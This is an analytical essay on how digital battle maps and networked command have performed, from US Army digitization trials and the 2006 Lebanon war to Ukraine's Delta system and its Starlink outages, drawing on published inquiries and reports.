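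The division experiment of November 1997 tested division and brigade staffs, who directed a simulated battle from their command posts with no combat units in the field. Analysts at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, concluded that the digitized division killed more of the enemy, survived better and had more control over the pace of the battle than a non-digitized force.

Simulation is a reasonable way to exercise a staff, which sees most of a real battle through reports and screens. It is less suited to estimating casualties, because simulated casualties depend on the programmers' assumptions about how well units act on what they know. The brigade at Fort Irwin did not always exploit the openings its screens showed, probably because it lacked experience with them. Shipley drew a more modest lesson from the division experiment, that information overload was a major problem and that procedures should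 limit what each person receives.

GAO called the evidence inconclusive because models and simulations had shown significant gains but units in the field had not. It also found that systems inside the same command post could show different pictures. The Army had separate systems for manoeuvre, artillery, air defence, intelligence and supply, and a change in one did not automatically update the others. If the operations staff moved a friendly unit on their system, somebody had to type the change into the artillery system or send it a message. Until then, the artillery officer saw the unit's old position. Setting up each system's database took 12 to 15 weeks and the help of civilian engineers.

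The Army nevertheless planned to equip most of the 4th Infantry Division by December 2000, almost a year before the full operational test of FBCB2, and to spend $128.5 million on 3,098 sets before that test. GAO considered this highly risky and recommended that the Army show that the systems improved combat results before extending them beyond the first division.

### The 2001 exercise

In early 2001, the Pentagon's test office found much progress in digitization but still called the capabilities immature and warned that FBCB2 might not work at the scale of a division, according to Nextgov's *Report card* (2001).

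That April, a brigade of the division returned to Fort Irwin for an exercise meant to demonstrate a finished capability, according to Nextgov's *Soldiers take digital battlefield* (2001). In 1997, the Army had strapped prototypes to vehicles and given them to troops who had hardly trained on them. An officer named Bell told Nextgov that units could now be comfortable with gaps between them "because we're fairly certain there is no enemy in the gaps".

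The riskiest inference to draw from such a display is that a gap contains no enemy, since it may only mean that no one has looked there. Bell was counting on better sensors to rule that out, and in open desert they may have done so. But four years earlier, the system had shown enemy forces less well than friendly ones, and an officer who is confident that a gap is empty has less reason to send a patrol to check.

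The Army declared the exercise a success. This time the opposing force attacked the network, but an Army spokesman said the attack failed, according to Route Fifty's *Army's first digitized division touts success at war game* (2001). If so, the exercise tested the network's defences but not whether the staff could keep the brigade fighting without its digital displays.

### The Stryker brigade, 2003

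The most impressive figures come from the Army's first Stryker brigade, an infantry brigade with a digital network, its own drones and the Stryker, a new wheeled armoured vehicle. Congress required an evaluation before the Army could deploy the brigade. In April and May 2003 the brigade fought mechanized forces at Fort Irwin and then lighter, irregular ones at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where it attacked a mock town.

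In a 2005 case study for the Pentagon, a RAND team led by Daniel Gonzales compared the Stryker brigade's performance at Fort Polk with that of a light infantry brigade without a digital network. The team scored the quality of information at about 10 per cent in the light brigade and about 80 per cent in the Stryker brigade. The light brigade took a day or more to reach a decision, while the Stryker brigade took about three hours. The light brigade lost about ten soldiers for each enemy casualty, and the Stryker brigade lost about one.

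The network was not the only reason for the brigade's success. GAO sent its own observers to both training centres, and its report *Military Transformation* (2003) attributes much of that success to the Stryker vehicle. Strykers let units do in minutes what took other infantry hours. In the attack on the mock town, they crossed rough ground by a restricted route, and one company arrived early enough to surprise the defenders. Infantry on foot would have given the defenders far longer to prepare, however good their maps were.

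The brigade was also organised differently. It had a whole reconnaissance squadron, drones, and specialists in intelligence and civil affairs, and the Army added aircraft, tanks and military police for the evaluation. Some of the rise in information quality must have come from having more people and sensors looking for the enemy, with the network then passing on what they found.

To separate these causes, the Army would have needed two more brigades, one on foot with the network and one in Strykers without it. If a Stryker brigade without the network had lost two soldiers for each enemy casualty, for example, the vehicles and the new organisation would account for a fivefold improvement and the network for a further twofold one, which would still be valuable but far less than tenfold.

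GAO's account of the staff is also hard to reconcile with a score of 80 per cent. GAO found that the brigade maintained its common operating picture inconsistently and incompletely. The reconnaissance squadron sent in more information than the staff could process. Commanders did not receive an accurate initial picture of the enemy or its likely actions, although they still carried out their missions. Only half the Strykers in each infantry platoon had FBCB2.

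Both accounts could be right. RAND concentrated on one part of the evaluation, while GAO covered two months, during which the staff improved with practice. Information can also be available on a network without anyone in the headquarters understanding it, as commanders in DARPA's simulated battles repeatedly showed. GAO relied partly on comments from observers trained to look for faults, so it may have made the staff seem worse than other new staffs.

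GAO and the Army both blamed most of the weaknesses on too little training. The brigade's staff practised again in a command-post exercise before it left for Iraq, and its commander then said he had no reservations about its readiness. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a light brigade whose staff had practised as intensively, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from training alone.

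### The invasion of Iraq and Objective Peach

American forces were already using these systems in combat while the Stryker brigade was training. The Office of Force Transformation's study of the 2003 invasion reports that commanders who could see where their own forces were made decisions faster and with more confidence. A US Army War College study of V Corps and the 3rd Infantry Division, which advanced on Baghdad, similarly credits long-range communications and networked displays with helping senior commanders exploit openings and coordinate units that were moving fast and far apart.

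These accounts rest largely on what participants said after a quick victory over a weak opponent. Users are well placed to say what they found useful, and a division spread over a hundred kilometres of desert clearly needs a tracker. But people can act quickly and confidently and still be wrong, as the simulated infantry missions with blue force tracking also suggested.

The battalion that seized Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 km south-west of Baghdad, had a very different experience. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion of the 3rd Infantry Division captured the bridge on 2 April, and the journalist David Talbot described what followed in *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004). Marcone had received one useful warning, that a single Iraqi brigade was moving south from Baghdad's airport. That night and early the next morning, three brigades with at least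 25 tanks and 5,000 soldiers attacked him from different directions. His force of about 1,000 beat them off.

Marcone said the bridge was among the most important pieces of ground in the campaign and nobody had been able to tell him what was defending it. He therefore knew his picture was incomplete and was not trusting an empty map. The icons for friendly units worked, but the sensors that might have detected the Iraqi columns reported to higher headquarters, and battalions on the move had poor links for receiving their information.

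Senior officers and Marcone could thus give different but honest accounts of the same network in the same week. A corps commander mainly needs to know where his divisions are, and the system was good at showing that. A battalion commander at a bridge can usually see or radio his own companies, and mainly needs to know what enemy forces are approaching. A study based mostly on senior officers' accounts will therefore make the common operating picture look better than one based on accounts from battalions.

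RAND later studied the American forces that held northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005, when the 101st Airborne Division handed over to one Stryker brigade and then another. These were real operations lasting many months, which made them a much better test than two weeks at a training centre. But the insurgency kept changing, and a brigade with attached units had replaced a whole division, so differences in the forces' results could have come from the enemy or the number of soldiers as easily as from the network.

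### Next Generation Command and Control, 2025–2026

The 4th Infantry Division is again the Army's test unit, this time for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new system meant to give a whole division shared data and applications. Anduril, Palantir and other companies supply the software.

The division carried out the first live-fire missions with the Army's next-generation command-and-control prototype at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025 (Heininger, 2025, *'It's about lethal formations'*). Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that by the following February the division had gone from one networked artillery system to six and had tested supply functions, tracking of soldiers' vital signs and ways to overcome jammers. That month an Army howitzer fired on a target that the Marine Corps had supplied through its own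 data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This is progress from 1999, when a soldier had to retype a position to move it between two Army systems in the same command post.

The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a May exercise in which the division used the system at full scale. In June the Army settled on a common data layer, with Anduril in charge, and said the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions would quickly begin to adopt it.

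The hardest trial came only after that decision, when the division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in July 2026 and faced a dedicated opposing force, as its predecessors had in 1997 and 2001. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the opposing force and the desert had been a great opportunity to stress the whole system. According to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, he called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and said the division would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system. Army officials still judged it ready to expand.

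The announced results mostly concern what the system can connect and how large a force can use it. They are closer to Hartzog's figure of 85 per cent working prototypes than to RAND's figures for decisions and casualties. The Army does not appear to have published a comparison with a division on older equipment, or measurements of how accurate the picture of the enemy was and how quickly staffs acted on it. The software is far more mature than in 1997, so a fair comparison might well favour the system this time.

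The Army also does not appear to have announced a phase in which it took the network away altogether. Jamming is a useful test and a clear improvement on the rules of 1997. But if the network overcomes the jamming, the staff keeps its screens, and the exercise does not test what those officers could do without them. A better network breaks down less often, so the Army has fewer chances to find out by accident.

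A first test would be cheap because the training centre's instruments already record where the vehicles are. Controllers could switch off the displays without warning for one night, ask the staff to mark every friendly and known enemy unit on a paper map at dawn, and measure the errors. Comparing staffs that had used NGC2 for a month with staffs that had used it for a year would begin to show whether the ability to track units without the displays fades.

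## Israeli commanders and their screens in the 2006 Lebanon war

After the 2006 Lebanon war, critics accused Israeli brigade and division commanders of watching the fighting on plasma screens inside Israel instead of being with their troops. Israelis called them "plasma commanders". Official inquiries confirmed that many of them had stayed in the rear, but there is much less evidence that the screens kept them there or misled them.

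The war began on 12 July, when fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran and Syria, crossed into Israel, killed three Israeli soldiers and seized two. Israel relied at first on air strikes, and from 17 July sent growing numbers of ground troops into Lebanon. It accepted a ceasefire on 14 August, while Hezbollah was still firing rockets.

### What the inquiries found

Postwar investigations found "egregious cases" of commanders relying on sensor feeds instead of going to the front, according to a Defense News report quoted in *Tech Terrible for Israeli Ops?* (2006). The commander of Division 162 reportedly ran the whole war from well inside Israel, crossing the border only for two brief visits.

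The Winograd Commission, the government's inquiry, criticised brigade and division commanders who preferred "long distance" command, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'*. Its stated reason was that soldiers fight with more determination when their commanders share the danger, and it said it did not doubt these officers' skills. This complaint is narrower than the popular one, because a commander who stays away can harm morale and still understand the battle well.

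*We Were Caught Unprepared* (Matthews, 2008), a US Army historian's study of the war, quotes an official investigation of Division 91, which found that commanders "were not present with their troops during important battles". Brigade commanders did not properly understand their missions, and one battalion sat in the same place for days. The study also repeats an Israeli press report that only one of 11 brigade commanders ever entered Lebanon, but that figure comes from a single newspaper.

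Matthews mainly blames a doctrine built on air power and the ground forces' loss of skills during years of policing Palestinian areas. His own conclusions do not mention screens. Kober, in *The Israel defense forces in the second Lebanon war*, also emphasises policing, as well as late recognition that this was a war and excessive concern to avoid casualties. The causes he lists include false ideas inspired by the "revolution in military affairs", the theory that sensors, networks and precision weapons had transformed war. Faith in screens fits here as one part of a larger mistake.

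### Who had the screens

Defense News called the war Israel's "first digitized ground war", but the digital equipment seems to have been mostly in headquarters. A paper in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the proceedings of a military-history congress, describes computers sending updated pictures to comfortable command posts behind the battle zone. Division and even brigade headquarters stopped moving, and their intelligence officers found it harder to turn what they received into moves for the units fighting the enemy.

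Israel's networked map for fighting units, the Digital Army Program or Tzayad, came after the war. Yaakov Katz of The Jerusalem Post reported in 2009 that the army had just tested it for the first time, in a single division. A company commander in a Lebanese village in 2006 therefore probably had no such display. Headquarters had an operating picture, but field units, who were best placed to correct it, could not see it.

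### Bint Jbeil

Bint Jbeil, a town near the border, had symbolic value for both sides. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, gave a victory speech there in 2000, after Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon, and said Israeli society was as weak as a spider web. Israel named its plans for the area "Steel Webs", apparently in reply. The Winograd Commission (2008) reports that Steel Webs 2 was approved for Division 91 on 22 July. The troops began to carry it out the next day, and that evening their superiors issued Steel Webs 3.

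The table compares what headquarters believed with what soldiers met, beginning with the nearby village of Maroun al-Ras. The details come from Matthews.

| Place and date | At headquarters | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Maroun al-Ras, 17–18 July | Intelligence led a special forces unit to expect "a tent and three Kalashnikovs" | A steel door, a network of tunnels, and enough fighters almost to surround the unit |
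| Bint Jbeil, 25 July | The commander of Division 91, Gal Hirsch, told the press that his forces controlled the town | Israeli troops held positions around the town, but Hezbollah fighters were still inside |
| Bint Jbeil, 26 July | The chief of the general staff, Dan Halutz, ordered a single battalion to take the town | Fighters on upper floors ambushed two companies; nine soldiers died and 27 were wounded |

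Halutz's order to take Bint Jbeil with one battalion is poor evidence that screens deceived anybody. Udi Adam, who headed Israel's Northern Command, protested that the old quarter alone had more than 5,000 houses. Halutz overruled him because he wanted a "spectacle of victory" in the town where Nasrallah had spoken.

Hirsch's announcement fits the charge better. A town with brigades on several sides looks controlled on a map or in an aerial picture, no matter who is in the houses. But Matthews does not say what Hirsch based his claim on, and he may have been exaggerating to reporters.

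Headquarters learned of the fighting soon after it began. An eyewitness described officers at the Golani Brigade's command post shouting into encrypted phones to arrange the evacuation, and Hirsch telling Halutz that the fighting was too intense for helicopters to land. But commanders did not agree on the purpose of the attack, and Israel never fully secured the town. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Winograd Commission found that commanders at every level changed the orders before and during the battle and were still disagreeing while their soldiers fought.

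### How an aerial view draws command upward

Suppose a division commander watches drone video of a company that has stopped behind a wall. The street ahead looks empty, so he orders the company to move. The company commander suspects there are men on the upper floors whom the video does not show, but he obeys because a general is watching. Next time, he waits to be told what to do. The general must now direct this company too, though he knows less about its street than the company commander does. Higher commanders in Ukraine have since faced the same temptation to direct small units by drone video.

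Close control from a screen worked well in the West Bank. Yehuda Wegman, a retired Israeli armoured-brigade commander, explains in *The Struggle for Situation Awareness in the IDF* (2008) that policing there involved small forces and few events, so headquarters could follow every movement down to the individual soldier. If steering a company takes ten minutes of a commander's attention each hour, one arrest raid uses a sixth of his time. A division with 27 companies in action would need four and a half hours of attention every hour. Its commander will probably steer the few companies he can see and neglect the rest.

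Hezbollah had also prepared for aerial surveillance. Matthews cites a report that it built some bunkers in the open, where Israeli drones could watch, and that nearly all of these were decoys. The most important real bunkers were up to 40 metres underground. A commander viewing aerial images could therefore see mostly decoys.

Senior headquarters made small decisions in 2006. The chief of the general staff set the size of the force for one town, and for more than a week higher headquarters cancelled Division 162's attempts to capture another, Ghandouriyeh. But fear of casualties, which the Winograd Commission thought had an unusual influence on senior commanders, could have led them to make the same decisions even if they had only had telephones.

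The ambush at Wadi Saluki on 12 August, which critics linked to the absence of Division 162's commander, does not fit the theory neatly either. The false assurance that the high ground above the valley was secure came from infantry on the ground, not from a camera. When 24 tanks began to cross, Hezbollah hit 11 of them with missiles, and eight tank crewmen and four infantrymen died. Matthews thinks the infantry had probably occupied some buildings and done little to clear the heights, which a commander on the spot might have noticed.

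The trapped tank crews then called for artillery and air support, but Northern Command refused because it feared hitting its own infantry. A reliable shared map of friendly positions might have made that support possible. In this respect, the division may have had too little digital equipment at the front.

### The rival explanations

Wegman considers the screens a symptom. He thinks commanders who had spent years policing Palestinian areas carried on as before because nobody made them switch to war. His best evidence is from October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel and its commanders had no plasma screens. The Agranat Commission, which investigated that war, found that commanders still kept running the fighting from their operations rooms, for hours in the north and days in the south. Ariel Sharon, then a general, urged the head of Southern Command to order them all forward.

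But in 1973 the commanders did eventually move, while Wegman says the army never adjusted in 2006. He blames lost training and the greater difference between policing and war. The screens may also have contributed, because live video can make an officer feel well informed when he knows very little. In an operations room with only a radio, he would soon realise how little he knew. The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

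Moshe Kaplinsky, the army's deputy chief of staff from 2005 to 2007, supports much of Wegman's account. He writes in *The IDF in the Years before the Second Lebanon War* that the army deliberately kept brigade commanders in the rear in the West Bank, where waiting a day or two to arrest someone seldom mattered. He thinks it is unfair to call those officers "plasma commanders". But in Lebanon, he writes, "some of us stayed close to our plasma screens". He blames senior leaders, including himself, for failing to make the army behave as if it were at war. They did not open the supreme command post at the start, and they kept holding routine meetings to approve operations. Kaplinsky's admission is more credible because he has a reputation to protect, since Halutz sent him to Northern Command during the war as his personal representative.

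His training figures are also hard to dismiss. The army's training budget fell from 1 billion shekels in 2001 to half that in 2006. The reserves' share fell from about 500 million to 150 million, and in 2003 they received nothing. Some officers led full companies into Lebanon without ever having trained with them. The army reported that none of the tank crews at Wadi Saluki used their smoke screens. Poor training explains that failure much better than where a general was positioned.

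Unclear orders would have confused commanders whether they were at the front or at a screen. In April 2006 Halutz approved a new doctrine, about 170 pages long and full of abstract terms. Ron Tira, an air force reservist who planned campaigns, told Matthews that many experienced officers did not understand more than half of it. Hirsch used its vocabulary in Division 91's orders, which Tira called impossible to understand. An Israeli veteran writing for The Cove, an Australian Army website, recalls that written orders came to include abstract theory.

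The timetable for the last offensive was also unclear. The government gave the army 60 hours to finish, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Winograd IDF plans were anything but best laid*. About 20 hours later, Halutz updated the orders to allow 72 hours, but at least one division's orders still allowed 96 hours for the first stage alone.

Ground troops went in late and in small numbers because Israel relied on air power. Halutz, the first airman to head Israel's armed forces, rejected an existing plan for a ground invasion and hoped that bombing would force Hezbollah to give way. When it did not, he ordered limited raids. According to The Washington Times (2008), the Winograd Commission found that soldiers and commanders did not see why they should risk their lives for places they would soon leave. Both this doctrine and command by screen assume that an army that can see and strike a place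 from a distance has less need to go there.

Supply was also poor. The State Comptroller of Israel's *מוכנות צה"ל למלחמה בתחום מלאי התחמושת* (2008), an audit of ammunition stocks, found shortages of some types during the war. Matthews quotes a reservist as saying that 25 soldiers in one reserve brigade collapsed from dehydration. Shortages slowed attacks, but they do not explain why a division claimed to control a town it had only partly surrounded.

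Policing and lost training probably explain most of what went wrong, including the habit of commanding from the rear, which the screens made more comfortable. A stronger test would compare brigades whose commanders went forward with similar brigades whose commanders stayed in Israel. None of the inquiries appears to have published such a comparison.

### Where a division commander should stand

A division commander cannot lead from the front company, because he has to coordinate several brigades, artillery, aircraft and supply, and needs working communications to do it. In Bint Jbeil he would understand one street very well and hear about everything else by radio. A general absorbed in a single drone feed has much the same problem, and he does not improve morale as his presence at the front would.

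Commanders have also been killed leading from the front. Colonel Dror Weinberg, who commanded the Hebron Brigade, was killed in November 2002 when he went to look for gunmen, and Kaplinsky points to the debate that followed. In *פיקוד מלפנים ופיקוד מוכוון משימה במלחמת לבנון*, Avi Dahan, an infantry battalion commander, counts a company commander, six platoon commanders, seven squad commanders and two platoon sergeants among his battalion's casualties in 2006. Most were leading their men at the time. Dahan says a commander should be where he has the most influence.

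That place changes during a battle, so the rule does not justify spending a whole war in one building. In 1973 Sharon suggested that commanders go forward with a small command group. The main headquarters can keep running behind them, so a general can visit the decisive point without losing touch with the rest of the division. He can also compare the screen with what he sees on the ground.

### What Israel changed

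Siboni (2017) reports in *The IDF implementing lessons learned from the second lebanon war* that the army defined three states (routine, emergency and war) and made the chief of staff responsible for declaring which one applies. A declaration of war triggers set actions, such as moving the high command's headquarters to a wartime footing. This addresses Kaplinsky's complaint, since commanders no longer have to work out for themselves that the routine has ended.

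After the war, Israel kept the screens but moved them closer to the front. In the 2009 exercise that Katz reported, Division 36 took its displays and commanders into the field to practise for a war with Syria. The army planned to give the new version of Tzayad to battalion commanders and possibly company commanders. An officer could mark a target on the map, and it would appear on the screens of tank, artillery and attack helicopter crews. The army credited the few Tzayad sets it had tried in Gaza earlier that year with preventing at least two friendly-fire exchanges.

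Giving front-line officers the picture corrects the imbalance of 2006, but it can also give their superiors more opportunity to interfere. Tzayad's designers meant the system to help subordinates carry out a commander's intent in their own way. Oded Basiuk, who commanded an armoured brigade when he wrote *מלחמת העצמאות של המפקדים*, argued that, given the army's culture and its officers' training and experience, it might instead lead to more detailed orders from above.

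In 2026 the IDF issued *שאלות ותשובות 20 שנים למלחמת לבנון השנייה*, a guide to help officers answer soldiers' questions on the war's twentieth anniversary. It addresses the "plasma commanders" by stating that commanders in the current fighting lead from the front and make decisions in direct contact with the enemy. It gives no figures, and an army's advice on answering its critics is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The IDF also accepts in the guide that the attack of 7 October 2023, when Israel's surveillance of the Gaza border failed, showed that writing lessons down had not been enough.

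## Dependence on Starlink and digital battle maps in Ukraine

Ukraine's battle map, Delta, runs in a web browser on phones, tablets and computers, so a drone crew and a brigade staff can work from the same picture. Israeli companies at the front in 2006 lacked the screens that their headquarters had. Many Delta users connect through Starlink, a satellite internet service that the American company SpaceX owns and can switch off. Ukrainian and Russian units have both lost Starlink during the war, which is a rough test of how soldiers manage without a picture they have come to depend on.

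### From a sighting to a strike

A Ukrainian volunteer group called Aerorozvidka built Delta, a digital battle map, after 2014. The group's drone reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before anyone could fire. The army resisted Delta for years and kept to paper maps and radios, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta and said it helped to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, Janes reported.

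James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group assisting Ukraine, describes how a vehicle spotted by a drone is added to the map in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator chooses about 30 live drone feeds in Vezha, Delta's video service. Software called Avengers scans the connected feeds and flags a probable vehicle. A person looks at the video, labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows (such as "car" or "howitzer") and publishes it to a shared layer of the map. Analysts can add radio intercepts or satellite images. Permissions determine which layers each user sees.

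Another module, Target Hub, then lists the friendly units available to strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026). In one underground command post, Méheut and Konovalova watched a duty officer log the position of a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A marker appeared on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

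A battalion chief of staff said that artillery now needs three to five minutes to fire after a unit reports an enemy position, down from at least 20. A soldier walking at 5 km/h covers 250 to 420 metres in three to five minutes, compared with about 1.7 km in 20.

A Delta marker also provides more evidence than the icons of 2003 did. A user can open it to see the time, the source, the name of the crew that reported it and often an image, and can then message that crew. This makes checking a marker quicker and more likely to catch an error, provided somebody does it in the few minutes before the strike.

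The video software is a less complete safeguard. Ukraine's defence ministry says that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. An operator who watches only the flagged feeds will miss the other 30 per cent, which trigger no alert. The 70 per cent figure does not measure how often the software flags something that is not an enemy vehicle.

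### Ukrainian teams against NATO units

More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part in an exercise in Estonia in 2025. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined the Estonian units and brought Delta. In a day of simulated strikes, the drone forces eliminated two battalions of a British and Estonian opposing force, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in CEPA's *The Heart of War*. One of the Ukrainian officers told Méheut and Konovalova that it was "like a carnival for us", with vehicles appearing on the map nonstop.

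Andreasen reports a similar result from a US Army training centre in Germany, where a Ukrainian force the size of a platoon (a few dozen soldiers) stopped an American armoured brigade (several thousand).

Neither exercise shows how much of the advantage came from the map. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience and permission to strike without asking a distant headquarters, and Andreasen himself calls the lesson organisational. The Stryker brigade's results in 2003 were hard to interpret for the same reason. But Andreasen also says that American crews often saw pieces of the fight, and that the information moved through their brigade too slowly for anyone to use. This suggests the Americans lacked shared information more than they lacked sensors, which is the problem Delta addresses.

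Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a Ukrainian technology charity, told CEPA that such tools had "dramatically reduced friendly fire". She gave no figures, and counts from earlier wars show how hard claims like this are to support.

### What needs the link

Delta works over any internet connection, but Ukrainian forces came to prefer Starlink because its terminals are easy to move and the signal is harder to jam or intercept, according to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. A command post with a cable connection can keep using the map when a forward team loses its satellite link. The table shows what a team with no internet connection would lose.

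| Step | With an internet link | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Headquarters and neighbours watch the drone's video | Only the crew sees it, if local radio or a fibre-optic cable controls the drone |
| Flagging it | Avengers scans many feeds | The crew has only the software on its own drone or control station |
| Reporting it | A marker appears on every permitted user's map | The crew reads out a position by radio and someone plots it |
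| Choosing a weapon | Target Hub lists available units | An officer calls round to find one |
| Striking | Any drone can fly, including those with a Starlink terminal aboard | Drones on local radio or cable can still fly |
| Recording the result | The next unit sees the target's history | The strike crew reports it by voice |

People who work with these systems disagree about how well they function without a connection. Shipovich says Delta and Kropyva, another Ukrainian system, can work offline. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a service that gathers feeds from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Both can be partly right. A stored map still shows the roads, the minefields and the last reported positions, but it stops updating, so after two and a half hours offline a Russian soldier on foot could be 12 km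 from his marker.

### The coverage loss of autumn 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing towards Kherson, in the south. According to a Reuters investigation published in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson and part of Donetsk. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Three people familiar with the order dated it to about 30 September and thought Musk feared that Russia would answer the advance with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

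Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery that relied on Starlink to aim struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops therefore failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, east of Kherson. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and Kherson, so the failure delayed the offensive but did not defeat it.

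Nobody has established how long the loss lasted. *Starlink system being used in Ukraine*, a Financial Times report from that October, quotes a person overseeing dozens of terminals as saying that those offline in some newly liberated places on Friday 7 October were working again by Sunday morning. If these included the Beryslav terminals, the loss there lasted about nine days.

According to Panfilovych in *Ukrainian military complains about Starlink disruptions on the front line*, outages also occurred near Kharkiv, Zaporizhzhia and Luhansk, and officials said they began when troops crossed the front line into Russian-held territory. That pattern fits a coverage boundary drawn along the old front, which advancing troops would cross. Western officials thought Russian jamming might explain some of the failures, and jammers also tend to be near the front. The troops could not tell which was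 the cause, and some made panicked calls to helplines.

### The outage of July 2025

On the evening of 24 July 2025, a software failure inside SpaceX's network disconnected Starlink users around the world. At 10:41 p.m., Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front. It returned between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m., according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025). Brovdi said the outage lasted 150 minutes.

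He said missions continued without live video and crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. He presumably meant the video sent to headquarters, since a pilot can often still see through the drone's own radio link. But Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that one drone commander told Reuters his unit had postponed several operations. A later worldwide outage began at 7:28 a.m. and started to clear at 8:02, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

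Ukraine's front held through both outages, but that is weak evidence that its forces can fight without Starlink. Russian troops were using smuggled terminals and presumably lost service at the same moment, so neither side had much chance to exploit the other's outage. A unit can also postpone an attack for two hours, but it would have to defend itself immediately if an enemy whose systems still worked attacked.

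### What Russian units lost in February 2026

On 5 February 2026, the date given by the Polish research centre OSW, SpaceX agreed to Ukraine's request to disconnect every Starlink terminal in the country that was not on a Ukrainian list. Russian forces lost service, but an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, cited by OSW, said the cutoff caused no serious problems for Ukrainian forces.

Russian mobile infantry and drone teams near the front suffered most from the shutdown, because rear headquarters could use cables or fixed satellite dishes, according to The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (2026). But The Insider reports that the Russian war correspondent Vladimir Romanov wrote that most command posts were "sitting without feeds". Drones that carried Starlink terminals could no longer use them. Pilots went back to radio, and a Ukrainian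 deputy battalion commander said he could now intercept their messages, according to Post (2026) in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*. In an intercepted communication, one soldier complained that all they had left was "radios, cables and pigeons", Naber (2026) reports in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*. Some units put large antennas on tall buildings, where Ukrainian drone crews could see them.

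In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more ground than it lost, for the first time since 2023. SpaceX's Starlink cut-off probably helped an offensive that had already begun. The first reports of new Ukrainian attacks came shortly before SpaceX acted, according to *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia’s communications problems* (Sedlák, 2026). Another possible factor is that, at about the same time, the Kremlin had begun blocking Telegram, a messaging app that many Russian troops used to pass information.

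Axe (2026) quotes a sensible middle assessment from Colonel Ants Kiviselg, who headed Estonia's military intelligence centre. Kiviselg said that the Russian chain of command had not collapsed, but that the disruption to orders and coordination had supported the Ukrainian counterattacks.

The slow Russian advance since then doesn't prove that losing Starlink was the main cause either. Russian forces gained about 38 square kilometres in July 2026, and their monthly rate had changed little since February, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026). By May, Russian units were reportedly already receiving large numbers of new domestic satellite terminals. If losing Starlink had been the main reason for the slow advance, one would expect the pace to recover somewhat as replacements arrived, unless they worked badly.

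Russia has since begun to use its own satellite network, Rassvet, for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). A third batch of Rassvet satellites was in orbit by 4 December, according to *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* (Vivdych, 2026).

Ukraine would probably suffer more from losing Starlink than Russia did. Post argues that Ukraine relies on online coordination to preserve its soldiers' lives, while Russia's small, scattered assaults hardly need it. Russia also has far more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can reach 50 km or more without a radio signal.

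### The speed limit of October 2026

The measures that stopped Russian drones from using Starlink created a new dependence for Ukraine. Ordinary terminals in the country now lose their connection at speeds just over 70 km/h. Ukrainian drones avoid that limit by using special accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which the Pentagon manages.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, those accounts began to drop out too, at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the White House had directed the Pentagon to limit the service. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and a senior American official denied that President Trump had asked for the limits, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine,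 sources say* (2026). By 15 October drones could again fly at up to 160 km/h, and on 24 October Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026) reported that the limits had ended. In November President Zelenskyy told European leaders of further restrictions, according to Jewett's *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access* (2026).

A speed limit disables a terminal on a fast drone but not one on the roof of a command post, so this episode tested drone control more than the shared map. Ukrainian units cancelled some missions. Yet the share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell only from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). A drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under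 control, and that everyone had known this day would come. Preparation and the quick partial restoration may each explain part of the small effect.

### Directing soldiers by drone video

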